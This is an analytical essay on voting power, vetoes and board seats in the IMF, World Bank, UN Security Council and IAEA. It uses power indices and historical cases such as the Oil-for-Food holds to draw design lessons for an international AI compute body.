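At a simple majority, the United States has more voting power than voting weight. Using the IMF's weights from 2015, Kurz found that an American weight of 16.74 percent gave it 24.26 percent of the Banzhaf power. Petróczy repeated the calculation for the current 191 members:

| Member | Banzhaf power at 50% | Banzhaf power at 85% | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
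| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.90% | 5.31% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
| Nauru | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The American advantage at the 50 percent threshold arises because the other members are smaller and, on the index's assumptions, vote independently, so their votes partly cancel out. The United States decides the result whenever the others' yes votes add up to between about 33.5 and 50 percent of the total. If the others vote by coin toss, a rough calculation with the same weights suggests that this happens about three times in four. That figure does not estimate how often the United States decides an actual loan.

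Japan and the United States have the same value in the 85 percent column, as Kurz also found with the older weights, but only the United States can block a decision alone. Founders of a compute body who looked only at this number could badly misread a rule.

Petróczy also asked which threshold would bring members' power closest to their voting weight. She calculated the Banzhaf index for every whole-number threshold from 50 to 87 percent and compared the results with the weights. The best fit was at 58 or 59 percent, depending on how she measured the difference. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.93 percent of the power, very close to its weight, and no member's power would differ from its weight by more than about 3 percent in relative terms.

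That improvement would make proposals harder to pass. With a 58 percent threshold, only about 26 percent of possible coalitions could pass one, compared with about half under a simple majority. Whether many loans would actually fail depends on how often members disagree, which the index doesn't measure. But the index does show that founders who have spent years negotiating weights could undo much of that work by choosing the threshold carelessly.

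Cutting a member's voting weight does not always reduce its power. A 1980 study by Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter, cited by Petróczy, found that a proposed change to the IMF's rules would have lowered the voting weights of 38 countries but raised their Banzhaf power.

The choice of power index matters most when one member is far larger than the rest. Petróczy considers a body in which one member has 20 percent of the votes and 100 others split the rest equally, with a threshold of 50 percent. The large member has about 74 percent of the power by the Banzhaf index and about 25 percent by the Shapley–Shubik index. She prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing evidence that Shapley–Shubik understates the influence of a dominant shareholder. For a compute body with one large chip owner and many small members, a threefold difference between the indices is a reason not to rely heavily on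 either.

### How the largest shareholder influences single projects

The United States can't pass or block a loan alone at either institution, but researchers have found that countries it favours tend to get more money or easier terms. Some of the best-known work, by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, looks at developing countries that hold a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, where the United States needs other members' votes to pass a resolution. Malis and colleagues cite this work and later research as finding that a country receives larger IMF loans and World Bank commitments while it holds such a seat.

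A seat on the Security Council doesn't make a country's roads or power stations a better investment, so if lending rises during its term and falls afterwards, the quality of its projects is an unlikely explanation. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland also describe a case in which a loan was used as a threat rather than a reward. Zimbabwe faced new conditions on an IMF loan for having voted against an American-backed resolution on Iraq, and in 1992 it reversed its position in the council.

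Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan studied the conditions that the World Bank attaches to its loans, such as policy reforms that the borrower must carry out. They found that countries politically important to the United States received fewer and less stringent conditions. They argue that the Bank's officials absorb the preferences of the states they answer to. If they are right, the United States doesn't have to intervene in each case, and its influence may not appear in any meeting record.

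Randall Stone describes more deliberate control. He argues that the IMF operates under two sets of rules. The formal rules support decisions by consensus, while the informal ones give powerful states exceptional access when they want it. In one version of the argument, the staff tell the American directors how much the IMF would concede in negotiations with a borrower, but don't tell the other directors, so that the information doesn't leak. This makes it harder for those directors to object to the terms the staff propose, because they don't know what terms the staff could have obtained.

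Other large shareholders also have such influence. Mark Copelovitch found that the five largest jointly shape the size and conditions of IMF loans, and that the staff gain more freedom when those five disagree. Timon Forster, Dan Honig and Alexandros Kentikelenis examined board members' comments in 3,111 IMF discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Comments by the United States, Germany, Japan, France and Britain correlated with their trade and aid interests in the country concerned. This is good evidence of those states' preferences, but weaker evidence that the IMF acted on them.

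China has also influenced the World Bank informally, without needing a majority on the board. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials reportedly blocked a report that recommended reforms to the country's state-owned companies, and they pressured the Bank to improve China's rating in a major publication.

All of this research is hard to interpret because countries that are close to the United States may also have economic policies that the IMF and the World Bank would support anyway. The evidence on Security Council seats is less vulnerable to this problem because the seats rotate. Malis and colleagues cite a 2021 challenge by Copelovitch and Ryan Powers to the view that powerful states control international organizations.

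### A model of staff who want their projects approved

Malis and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require secret orders. In their mathematical model, the staff care only about getting projects approved. Before a vote, the staff know whether the dominant state supports a project and have an imperfect estimate of how much good it would do. They then decide whether to recommend the project, and if they do, they share their estimate with the members.

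A project passes if it has at least half of the weighted votes. Let a be the dominant state's share of the votes and m the fraction of the other members' votes in favour. If the dominant state supports the project, it passes when a + (1 − a)m is at least one half. If the dominant state opposes it, (1 − a)m has to reach one half without help. The support that the staff need from the other members therefore depends on a:

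| Dominant state's votes | Others' support needed if it is in favour | Others' support needed if it is against |
|---|---|---|
| 16.05% (the United States at the World Bank) | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Preparing a proposal takes staff time, and a rejection damages the staff's reputation. Let c be the value of that time, r the reputational damage and b the benefit of an approval. The staff recommend a project only if its chance of approval is at least (c + r)/(b + r). If c is 1, r is 5 and b is 10, for example, the chance must be at least 40 percent.

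A project that the dominant state likes can have a high enough chance of board approval even if its estimated value is fairly modest. A project that it dislikes needs a much higher estimated value, because more of the other members must support it. The staff therefore apply a lower standard to the dominant state's favourites, which Malis and colleagues call shading. Because some of the projects the dominant state dislikes never reach the board, the board may approve nearly every project it considers and still give that state much of what it wants.

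As a result, approved projects that the dominant state supports are worse for development, on average, than approved projects it doesn't support. In the main version of the model, this difference arises because the two groups had to pass different tests, not because the dominant state prefers bad projects. It cares only about a project's political value to itself.

Better information can weaken shading. If the staff can estimate a project's value accurately, the other members rely more on that estimate and are more likely to agree. A good project then gets far more than 60 percent of their votes, and a bad one far less than 40, so the dominant state's vote seldom changes the outcome. A large vote share matters less in a body with expert staff.

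But the dominant state may not want to belong to such a body. In the model's limiting case where the staff know every project's true value, a dominant state that opposes at least half of the projects would never join. The voting rule also has to give the other members enough reason to stay. In the model's other limiting case, as the dominant state's share of the votes approaches one half, the staff recommend whatever it supports, and the others gain too little to justify paying.

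The model fits the history of both institutions, where the American share has declined as staff expertise and other members' wealth have grown. Other explanations also fit that history, so it provides only modest support for the model. The model also leaves out vote trading and voting blocs among the ordinary members, and a compute body would probably have both. If half of the other votes belonged to a rival's allies, the staff would have to consider that bloc as well as the dominant state.

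The basic mechanism would still apply to compute. Staff would have to judge how useful a proposed training run was, how dangerous it might be and how many chip hours it needed. They would have plenty of room to make more generous estimates when a large shareholder favoured the proposal. By custom, Americans have always led the World Bank and held the IMF's second-highest post. In a compute body, the right to choose the official who approves proposals could give a member as much influence as several percentage points of voting weight.

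### Loans the United States opposed

American influence over loan decisions has limits. The State Department reported in April 1978 that international lenders had voted on more than 500 loans since January 1977. The United States had voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and the lenders approved all 27. Between 1992 and 1996, American representatives at the development banks cast more than 100 votes against loans on environmental grounds, but the boards almost always approved the loans. In 2025 the World Bank's private-sector arm approved up to $250 million for a plant in Oman that would make material for solar panels, over the American director's objection.

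These cases rule out a general American veto over individual projects, but not shading, because a list of loans that reached a vote omits any that staff dropped beforehand. In the model, staff still propose a project that the dominant state opposes if it is good enough to win broad support from the other states. The model therefore predicts a run of American defeats on the disputed projects that do come to a vote.

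Lending to China changed more slowly. In 2021 Congress directed the American representatives at the World Bank's main lending arm to seek an end to China's borrowing. China's income was above the threshold at which the Bank begins to discuss ending a country's loans, but a 2018 agreement among the members left the final decision to the borrower. Lending continued, though annual financing from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank fell from $4.3 billion in 2020 to $2 billion in 2025.

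In October 2026 Bessent welcomed the planned end of World Bank lending to China as "an important milestone", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). The United States got the result it wanted, but it is hard to say how much its pressure contributed, because China's income had been above the threshold since 2016 and the country had $3.5 trillion in foreign exchange to pay for its own projects.

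### GDP, money or chips

A compute body with weighted votes would have to choose what to count, and the choice could matter more than the threshold. Suppose it has four members. A owns most of the chips. B is a rival with a large economy and fewer chips. C is rich and willing to pay, but has hardly any chips, and D is small in every respect. Their votes might look like this:

| Basis of votes | A | B | C | D | Who can pass a project by simple majority | Who can block alone at 85% |
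|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 36 | 30 | 22 | 12 | Any two of A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Money paid | 30 | 12 | 46 | 12 | C with any other member, or A, B and D together | A and C |
| Chips supplied | 70 | 20 | 7 | 3 | A alone | A and B |

GDP is the hardest of the three for a government to change quickly, so a member could not raise its share just before an important vote. Weighting votes by GDP would also give a real say to large economies that have few chips. But GDP does not reflect what each state puts into the pool. In the example, B and C could together decide what ran on A's machines, and A would have the same reason to leave as a chip owner outvoted in the General Assembly. GDP suits a worldwide cap better than a pool, because a cap affects a country's economy whether or not it has contributed any chips.

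How to measure GDP would also be contentious. Adjusting for purchasing power parity raises the shares of countries with low prices, but a country can't buy imported chips at its domestic prices. States that wanted more votes for India or Indonesia would favour this adjustment, while market exchange rates would suit those that wanted votes to reflect the ability to buy hardware. The IMF's blend of the two measures is a compromise between these positions.

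Basing votes on money paid would reward states that finance the pool, including those that can't make or buy many chips. It would also give contributors more power, which gives existing members a reason to refuse money. China has been willing to pay more into the parts of the international financial institutions where extra money brings few or no extra votes, but its contributions to their core resources depend on a wider agreement about shares. A compute body short of funds might likewise turn away a rich state's offer because the other members didn't want to give it more votes.

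The timing of payments can also affect voting power. Kurz recorded the IMF's weights in February 2016, when some members had paid for their latest quota increases and others had not. The United States temporarily had 23.26 percent of the votes, and its Banzhaf power at a simple majority was 45.41 percent. The compute body could avoid such swings by changing all members' votes on one date, after all contributions had arrived.

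Weighting votes by chips would be the easiest rule for the main suppliers to accept and the hardest for everyone else. A member with 70 percent of the chips could approve any project alone. White thought this kind of control would keep other states out of the IMF. Applying the IMF's exponent to the chip shares in the example would reduce A's votes only from 70 percent to about 68. The founders would need a much stronger correction, such as a limit on any one member's votes or a much larger allocation of basic votes.

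They would also have to decide how to count chips. If the rule measured performance, a member that contributed early would lose voting weight as its hardware aged, because newer chips do more work. A chip that one state owns and another hosts could count toward either state's votes. Votes could instead depend on how many chip hours each member uses, which would give more votes to the heaviest users. The satellite organization Intelsat counted use of its own services in this way.

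Chips also differ from GDP and money in that one member may control another's supply. A state that makes advanced chips, or the machines needed to produce them, could refuse to sell them to a rival. If chips counted toward votes, these export controls would reduce the rival's votes as well as its computing power.

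## The UN Security Council: permanent members with vetoes

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each has a veto. The Council's rules give the veto to these countries by name, whereas the United States has a veto at the IMF only while it keeps enough votes. The General Assembly elects the Council's ten other members for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions and authorize force, and every UN member has to carry out its decisions.

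A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member. The veto does not apply to procedural matters, on which any nine votes are enough, according to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024). A permanent member therefore can't use its veto to keep a subject off the agenda. In 1945, however, the governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference declared that the veto would also cover the question of whether a matter is procedural. A compute body that exempted some decisions from the veto would have to settle who decides which ones are exempt, or a veto holder could treat every decision as subject to veto.

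### The veto as a weighted vote

If every member votes yes or no, the Council's rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each elected member has 1 vote and each permanent member has w votes. A resolution passes if all five permanent members and any four elected members support it, so the threshold can be 5w + 4. It fails if one permanent member opposes it, even if the other 14 members support it, so 4w + 10 must be less than 5w + 4, which means w must be greater than 6. Rushdi and Rushdi use w = 7, which gives a threshold of 39 out of 45 votes.

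The Banzhaf index follows from counting coalitions. Every winning coalition contains all five permanent members and would lose if any of them left. The ten elected members can form 1,024 different groups, counting the empty one. Of these, 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have three members or fewer, which leaves 848 that are large enough to win with the permanent five. An elected member is decisive only if exactly three of the other nine vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. Across all fifteen members, there are 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 cases in which a member is decisive, so a permanent member's index is 848/5,080 and an elected member's is 84/5,080.

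| | Permanent member | Elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Voting weight | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Shapley–Shubik share | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Winning coalitions it could make lose by leaving | 100% | 9.9% |
| Losing coalitions it could make win by joining | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The last two rows separate the power to block resolutions from the power to pass them, a distinction proposed by the sociologist James Coleman. The Banzhaf index combines the two. A permanent member can block every resolution that would otherwise pass, but its support would turn fewer than 3 percent of losing coalitions into winning ones.

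Adding elected seats does little to weaken the veto. Until 1965 the Council had six elected members, and a decision needed seven of eleven votes. Under the Banzhaf index, each permanent member of that Council had 18.1 percent of the voting power and each elected member had 1.6 percent. Adding four elected seats raised the elected members' combined share from 9.5 to 16.5 percent, but each permanent member could still block any substantive decision. If the founders of a compute body offered poorer states more seats in exchange for accepting great-power vetoes, those states' combined share of power would grow but remain fairly small.

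### Abstention

The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that, in practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, even though the Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In January 2020, resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, passed with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining. According to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, that had happened only three times before, most recently in 1973.

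The weighted version of the rule cannot describe such a vote, because one permanent member and all ten elected members would have only 17 of the 39 votes needed. Abstention also makes the elected members more important, because an elected member's yes vote has to replace that of each permanent member that abstains. A resolution needs four elected members when all five permanent members vote yes, and eight when only one does. Seven elected members can also block a resolution by not voting for it, even if all five permanent members want it.

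Abstaining lets a government accept a decision without endorsing it. A great power might let a rival's medical project use shared chips, for example, without having to defend a yes vote at home. Staying away is riskier. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when it recommended military help for South Korea, so the Soviets could not cast a veto.

The Charter also requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on settling the dispute peacefully. They may vote on sanctions and the use of force, including measures against themselves. A compute body could adopt a stricter rule barring each state from voting on its own projects. That would stop a state from vetoing an objection to its own training run, though an ally with a veto could still veto the objection.

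### A committee that approved contracts one by one

The Security Council's 661 Committee is a better guide to how vetoes would work on a long list of projects than the Council's own resolutions, which mostly deal with wars and crises. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned most trade with Iraq and created the committee, with all fifteen Council members on it, to oversee the ban. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which ran from 1996 to 2003, Iraq could sell oil if the money went into a UN account that paid for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil this way. For the first three years, the committee reviewed every import contract.

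Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth (2005) led an independent inquiry into the programme and reconstructed the committee's work in *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme*. The committee chose at its second meeting to decide everything by consensus. The minutes record no reason for this, and the Council itself had no such rule. The choice gave all fifteen members a veto, which only five have in the Council.

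An Iraqi ministry agreed a contract with a supplier, whose government sent it to the UN. UN staff checked the paperwork, including the price and whether money was available, and passed the contract to the committee. The contract was approved if no member objected within two days for food and medicine, or seven days for other goods. But any member could put a contract on hold, and holds could last for months.

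Although all fifteen members could use holds, the United States placed about 90 percent of them and Britain about 10 percent. Dutch, Norwegian and Syrian officials told the inquiry that their countries had never placed one. Staffing explained much of the difference. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 60 American officials in several departments examined proposed sales of goods that might have a military use. Few governments could assign that many people, and many relied on the Americans and the British to find the dangerous items. A veto over AI projects would similarly be most useful to states with enough experts to find a plausible objection.

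Members usually held contracts on the ground that Iraq might put civilian goods to military use. The United States applied this test more broadly than most members did. It also held contracts when it suspected a company was a front for the Iraqi government, or when it needed more time to read the documents. Goods on hold in spring 2002 included $34 million of water trucks, whose supplier had not yet given enough technical detail, and $9.2 million of oil-well equipment that included detonators. A year earlier, new holds had included diesel locomotives and FM radio transmitters, according to a United Nations update (2001).

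Holds affected a small share of contracts but a larger share of the money. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament in March 2000 that the UN had approved more than 96 percent of contracts and that Britain was holding only 166 of more than 17,500 applications. By May 2001, contracts on hold made up 17.8 percent of the value of everything sent to the committee. Around the start of March 2002, contracts worth $5.32 billion were on hold, according to the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002), and the total was still above $5 billion in April. The average contract on hold in March was worth about $2.5 million, roughly three times the average for all applications two years earlier. A compute body might likewise approve nearly all projects while a few states held up the largest ones.

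The approval procedure set a deadline for objecting to a contract but none for resolving the objection. In March 2002, 658 contracts worth almost $2 billion were still waiting for a decision from the member that had objected, more than 60 days after suppliers had answered requests for information. Suppliers were at fault for some other delays, having left requests unanswered for more than 60 days on another 252 contracts, worth $499 million.

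Other members disagreed about American motives. One Dutch official suggested to the inquiry that the holds were meant to help overthrow Iraq's government, while a Portuguese official thought they were restrictive but not arbitrary. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. That could mean that the controls worked or that the suspicions were exaggerated, and the record of holds isn't enough to tell which.

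The reviewers also missed a problem they were less interested in, and a right to refuse protects only against dangers that some member is looking for. Iraq made suppliers inflate their prices and pay back the difference as a kickback. UN staff sent the committee at least 70 reports of suspicious prices, but members appear to have put only one of those contracts on hold because of its price.

### Changing what happens by default

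The Council reduced the committee's role in two steps. From December 1999, UN staff could approve food, medicine and some other goods on a "green list" without the committee's consent. In May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1409, which introduced the Goods Review List of items that might have military uses and let staff approve everything else. GAO described the change as a move from forbidding all exports to Iraq unless the UN permitted them to permitting all goods except those on the list.

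The new rules also let the committee examine items individually, so staff could approve the rest of a shipment while members argued about one suspicious part. Previously, that part could hold up the entire contract. Members could still ask for copies of contracts that staff had approved, but they could no longer block those contracts.

The United States and Russia still had to agree on what to list, and they reached a deal on the most contentious categories, including computers and telecommunications, only in April 2002. A permanent member that could no longer block ordinary goods could use its Council veto to insist on a longer list. The dispute moved from individual contracts to a general rule, which gave the five permanent members a stronger position than the ten elected members, who had no veto.

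The backlog of contracts on hold fell by about 30 percent, from 2,119 in April to 1,480 at the end of July, according to United Nations figures and a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iraq's foreign minister still put the number at more than 2,000. Staff had to send old contracts through the new procedure, so the decline by July may understate the procedure's eventual effect.

For AI compute, the body could keep a similar list of the kinds of training that need approval and leave everything else to staff. A state could then no longer delay a rival's weather model by asking for more information. But a list works only if members can describe the dangerous uses in advance, and a training run is harder to describe than a detonator when its developers don't yet know what the model will be able to do.

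### How two members used holds to set a price

A refusal can also force a change of policy. Each month Iraq's state oil marketing company, SOMO, proposed a formula for the price of its oil, which needed the committee's approval. From 2000 Iraq demanded that buyers pay an illegal surcharge, which at one point was 50 cents a barrel. It wanted the official price low enough that buyers could pay the surcharge and still profit.

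Britain and the United States tried to shorten the period each price formula covered, so that it would stay closer to the market price, but they couldn't get a consensus. From October 2001 they instead put each formula on hold until the month was over and approved it only if it matched actual market prices. Tankers could still load oil, but buyers no longer knew in advance what they would pay.

Russia and China protested, but they could not lift another member's hold. Iraqi oil sales fell sharply from December 2001. Britain and the United States blamed the surcharge, while Russia and China blamed the uncertainty about prices. In August 2002 Russia relayed an offer from Iraq to end the surcharge if the committee ended retroactive pricing and let Iraq spend some of the oil money on the oil industry's costs. Iraq dropped the surcharge the following month, after collecting $228.8 million, but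 retroactive pricing stayed in place until the programme ended.

Two members had thus imposed a pricing policy that the committee would not adopt. They could do this because Iraq needed a new approval every month and because oil kept flowing, which made the holds easier to sustain. But sales fell, which left less money for civilian goods. By March 2002 the account had no funds for 744 approved contracts worth $1.73 billion, though the pricing dispute was probably only part of the reason.

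Veto holders in a compute body would have the same leverage if projects had to renew their access time every month. A single veto holder could refuse each renewal until the developers let it inspect their model, removed some of their training data or stopped working with a rival, and it wouldn't need a majority to support any of these conditions. Approving a project's full allocation at the start would give members fewer chances to do this, but it would make it harder to stop a run that turned out to be dangerous.

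Iraq tried to influence the veto holders too. Iraqi officials told the inquiry that they favoured companies from countries that seemed sympathetic to lifting sanctions, especially Council members. Russian companies bought $19.3 billion of Iraqi oil, nearly a third of the total. Chinese companies bought $4.9 billion, including purchases by a London subsidiary, and French companies bought $4.4 billion. The United States ranked 26th among the buyers' home countries. This is strong evidence that Iraq tried to buy support, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, because it chose countries that were already sympathetic. An AI developer seeking chip hours would have a similar reason to hire contractors in every state with a veto.

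### What an elected member's vote is worth

A permanent member needs at least eight other votes to pass a resolution, so even with its veto, the United States has a reason to court the elected members. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker tested whether it does so in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). They compared the aid each country received while it was on the Council with the aid it received in other years, adjusting for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

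American aid rose 59 percent when a country joined the Council, and aid from UN agencies rose 8 percent. For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. Kuziemko and Werker also used the number of *New York Times* articles about the Council to identify the years when its votes mattered most. In those years, the extra aid was about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN.

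The aid rose around the time of a country's election to the Council and fell back when it left. As with the extra IMF and World Bank lending to elected members, this timing makes explanations other than Council membership less likely. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's fund, over which the United States has long had unusual influence. This doesn't prove that the money changed particular votes, and some of it may have bought only goodwill. But the United States evidently values elected members' votes, which its veto can't replace when it wants a resolution passed.

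An elected member has only 1.7 percent of the Banzhaf power, but its support can be worth $45 million to a government that has eight votes and needs a ninth. Members of a compute body could likewise earn the most from their votes by staying undecided on a close decision about a great power's project.

### When members trade their consent

A veto holder can also trade its consent for support. In the UN's first decade, the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed applications from countries friendly to the West, while its own allies could not get enough votes to join. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its consent to one applicant depend on the admission of others, but the Soviet Union continued to set such conditions. In December 1955 the UN admitted sixteen countries in a single package, including Italy, Spain, Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania.

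The Soviet Union could not have won a vote to admit only its four allies. It got them in by blocking countries that other members wanted to admit. The court's advice made little difference because a government can always give some other reason for voting no.

Such a trade works only if each side gains more from its own project than it loses from the other's. Suppose two rival states both have vetoes, and each has a training run that is worth 5 to it. If each loses 3 from the other's run, both gain 2 by letting both runs go ahead, so they have a reason to trade. If each loses 6, both end up worse off by 1, so they are better off blocking both runs. Projects with mostly civilian benefits are closer to the first case. Two rivals training models for military use may well be in the second, where neither has a reason to trade its veto.

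A successful trade leaves less compute for states without a veto. If the two runs need 800 of the pool's 1,000 chip hours, 200 remain for everyone else. With enough votes, these states could still block the trade, as seven elected members of the Security Council can block a resolution, but both great powers would then have a reason to win some of them over.

### Why founders grant vetoes

The great powers would not have joined the UN without a veto. When smaller states objected strongly at the founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the Charter and told them that they could defeat the veto but would then have no Charter. According to Forethought, the powerful countries insisted on the veto, and the small ones insisted on a high majority so that a resolution would also need the votes of several elected members. Forethought calls the result "gridlock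 by default".

The veto's defenders can argue that it helps keep major powers in the UN. The United States never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy left it. All five permanent members have remained in the UN through the Cold War and several wars in which they supported opposite sides. The veto isn't the only reason they stayed, since UN membership brings many other benefits, but a power that can't be outvoted on its vital interests has less reason to leave.

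The argument is at least as strong for compute, because neither a pool nor a cap can achieve much without the main chip owners. Several draft AI agreements therefore include some form of veto. A state will also be more willing to contribute chips to a pool if it knows the other members can't use them for a project it considers a threat.

But the veto has a long record of causing deadlock. In February 2022, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, three abstained and Russia vetoed it. In December 2023, thirteen members voted for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it. Counting only such cases understates the problem, because diplomats often don't bring a resolution to a vote when they expect a veto.

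Deadlock also affected how the Oil-for-Food Programme ran. The rules called for at least four experts, called overseers, to check the oil sales. When two resigned, the United States and China disagreed about who should replace them. By June 1999 only one overseer was left, a Russian, and approving a contract took two, so the full committee had to approve each oil contract itself for more than a year. In 2000 the Council let the Secretary-General choose two more overseers, and its members agreed that neither should come from any of the five permanent members. Oil sales continued during the dispute with little expert supervision. Shortly afterward, Iraq began demanding surcharges.

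A member could use a veto to stop a dangerous run from being approved or to stop it from being shut down. A body that wanted vetoes to favour caution would therefore let members block approvals but not emergency shutdowns. Chip owners might reject that rule, because a majority could invent an emergency to shut down a run it disliked.

Founders also have to decide which states get a veto and for how long. The five permanent members must all ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each can block changes to its own status. India is now the most populous country but still has no permanent seat. Chip production could shift much faster than population. A compute treaty could make vetoes expire after ten years unless members renewed them, but a great power would have to believe it would still want to belong after its veto expired.

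## The International Atomic Energy Agency: board seats for the most technically advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons. Each member has one vote in its General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions. The board gives 13 of its seats to states it judges advanced in nuclear technology. These states have no veto and no extra votes, but they can stay on the board year after year while most other members wait for a turn.

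### How states get a seat

Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten states it considers "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Producing raw nuclear materials, mainly uranium and thorium, counts towards this. If any of the statute's eight regions has none of the ten, the board adds that region's most advanced member. The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South East Asia and the Far East one each. Several regions compete for the last two.

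A designated member serves for one year, and the board can designate it again any number of times. An elected member serves for two years and isn't eligible for re-election for the following term. The agency has about 180 members, so about 167 states share the 22 elected seats. If they took equal turns, each would sit on the board about one year in eight.

The board makes most decisions by a simple majority of members present and voting. It needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget and, according to Forethought, to choose the Director General, who runs the agency. The General Conference also decides most questions by simple majority, but needs two thirds for financial questions, amendments and the suspension of a member.

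If all 35 board members vote, the 13 designated states need five others to approve a project, but can block a budget on their own. The board can meet with only 24 members present, and 13 votes are then a majority. In practice, the designated states are unlikely to vote together. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists them for 2024–25 as the United States, seven of its allies (Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan), and Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa. If all 35 members vote, the United States and those allies would need ten more votes to pass a project.

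### Who judges which states are advanced

The statute sets no test for which states are most advanced, so the board decides, including the 13 states whose seats are at stake. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the agency's archives, describes several failed attempts to agree on a test. In 1988 a working group considered six ways to divide the seats, including by population, research capability, uranium production and financial contributions. It concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria, but its members couldn't agree on how much each should count.

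Without a test for which states are most advanced, the list has changed little. All ten states that held these seats in 1957 were on the 2024 list, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, though some lost their places in between. In 1977 the board designated Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. Russia has kept its seat despite invading Ukraine. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's conduct unacceptable for a designated member but acknowledged that the statute bases designation on technology.

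States that lose a designated seat can also return by election. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the Netherlands as a designated member in place of Belgium, which won an elected seat that September. Argentina and Brazil have traded places more than once. In 1963 Argentina had a designated seat and Brazil an elected one, and by 1973 they had swapped. Brazil won an elected seat again in September 2026, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report, so another Latin American state, probably Argentina, must have taken its designated seat. The ban on re-election covers only elected seats, so two neighbours can stay on the board almost permanently by alternating between the two kinds of seat.

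### How a member applies for nuclear material

The statute's project procedure is close to what a compute pool would need. A member that wants nuclear material, equipment or services for a peaceful project sends the agency a request explaining the project's purpose and extent. The agency can send experts to examine it. The board must then consider whether the project is useful and feasible, and whether its plans, money, staff and safety standards are adequate. It must also consider whether the applicant could get the resources elsewhere, how to distribute the agency's resources fairly, and the special needs of poorer regions. The statute sets no special majority for these projects, so a simple majority is enough.

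An approved applicant signs an agreement that allocates the material, sets the charges, forbids military use and allows inspections. If the applicant breaks its commitments and doesn't correct the problem, the board can suspend the assistance and demand the material back. A compute body could cut off access much more easily, but it couldn't take back a model that a state had already trained and copied.

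States that supply material decide how much to offer, but they can't choose which project receives it. The same rule in a compute pool would stop a great power from reserving the chips it contributes for its allies, though it could still contribute fewer chips or none.

The IAEA arranged its first supply of nuclear material in 1959, when Canada provided three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor, but few such deals followed. The United States and other suppliers mostly dealt with customers directly, which let them choose the customers and set their own conditions. The agency's projects came to consist mainly of training, expert advice and equipment. If chip owners can rent compute directly to the states they favour, an international board may similarly control only the compute they have left over.

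### The 2007 decision on Iran

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for continuing to enrich uranium, which can fuel reactors or, at much higher enrichment, bombs. Resolution 1737 limited the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for some work on light-water reactors. The agency's staff then reviewed 55 projects. Fifteen were in Iran itself, and the other 40 covered several countries. The staff's report, the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007), sorted them into three groups:

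| Recommendation | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Tests for foot-and-mouth disease, cancer medicines, safety at the Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| Screen each activity separately | 12 | General training in nuclear science, modernizing nuclear instruments |
| Stop | 10 | Planning future nuclear power, a new nuclear technology centre, treating cables with radiation |

The board adopted these recommendations by consensus on 8 March 2007 (DW, *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran*, 2007). Some accounts, including UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007), put the number of suspended projects at 22, which includes the 12 that could partly continue.

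At first, the United States and France wanted deeper cuts, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran, opposed cuts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA cuts Iran technical aid*. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA freezes nuke aid programs to Iran* reported that even states that usually supported Iran accepted the plan because the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had recommended it on the Security Council's authority.

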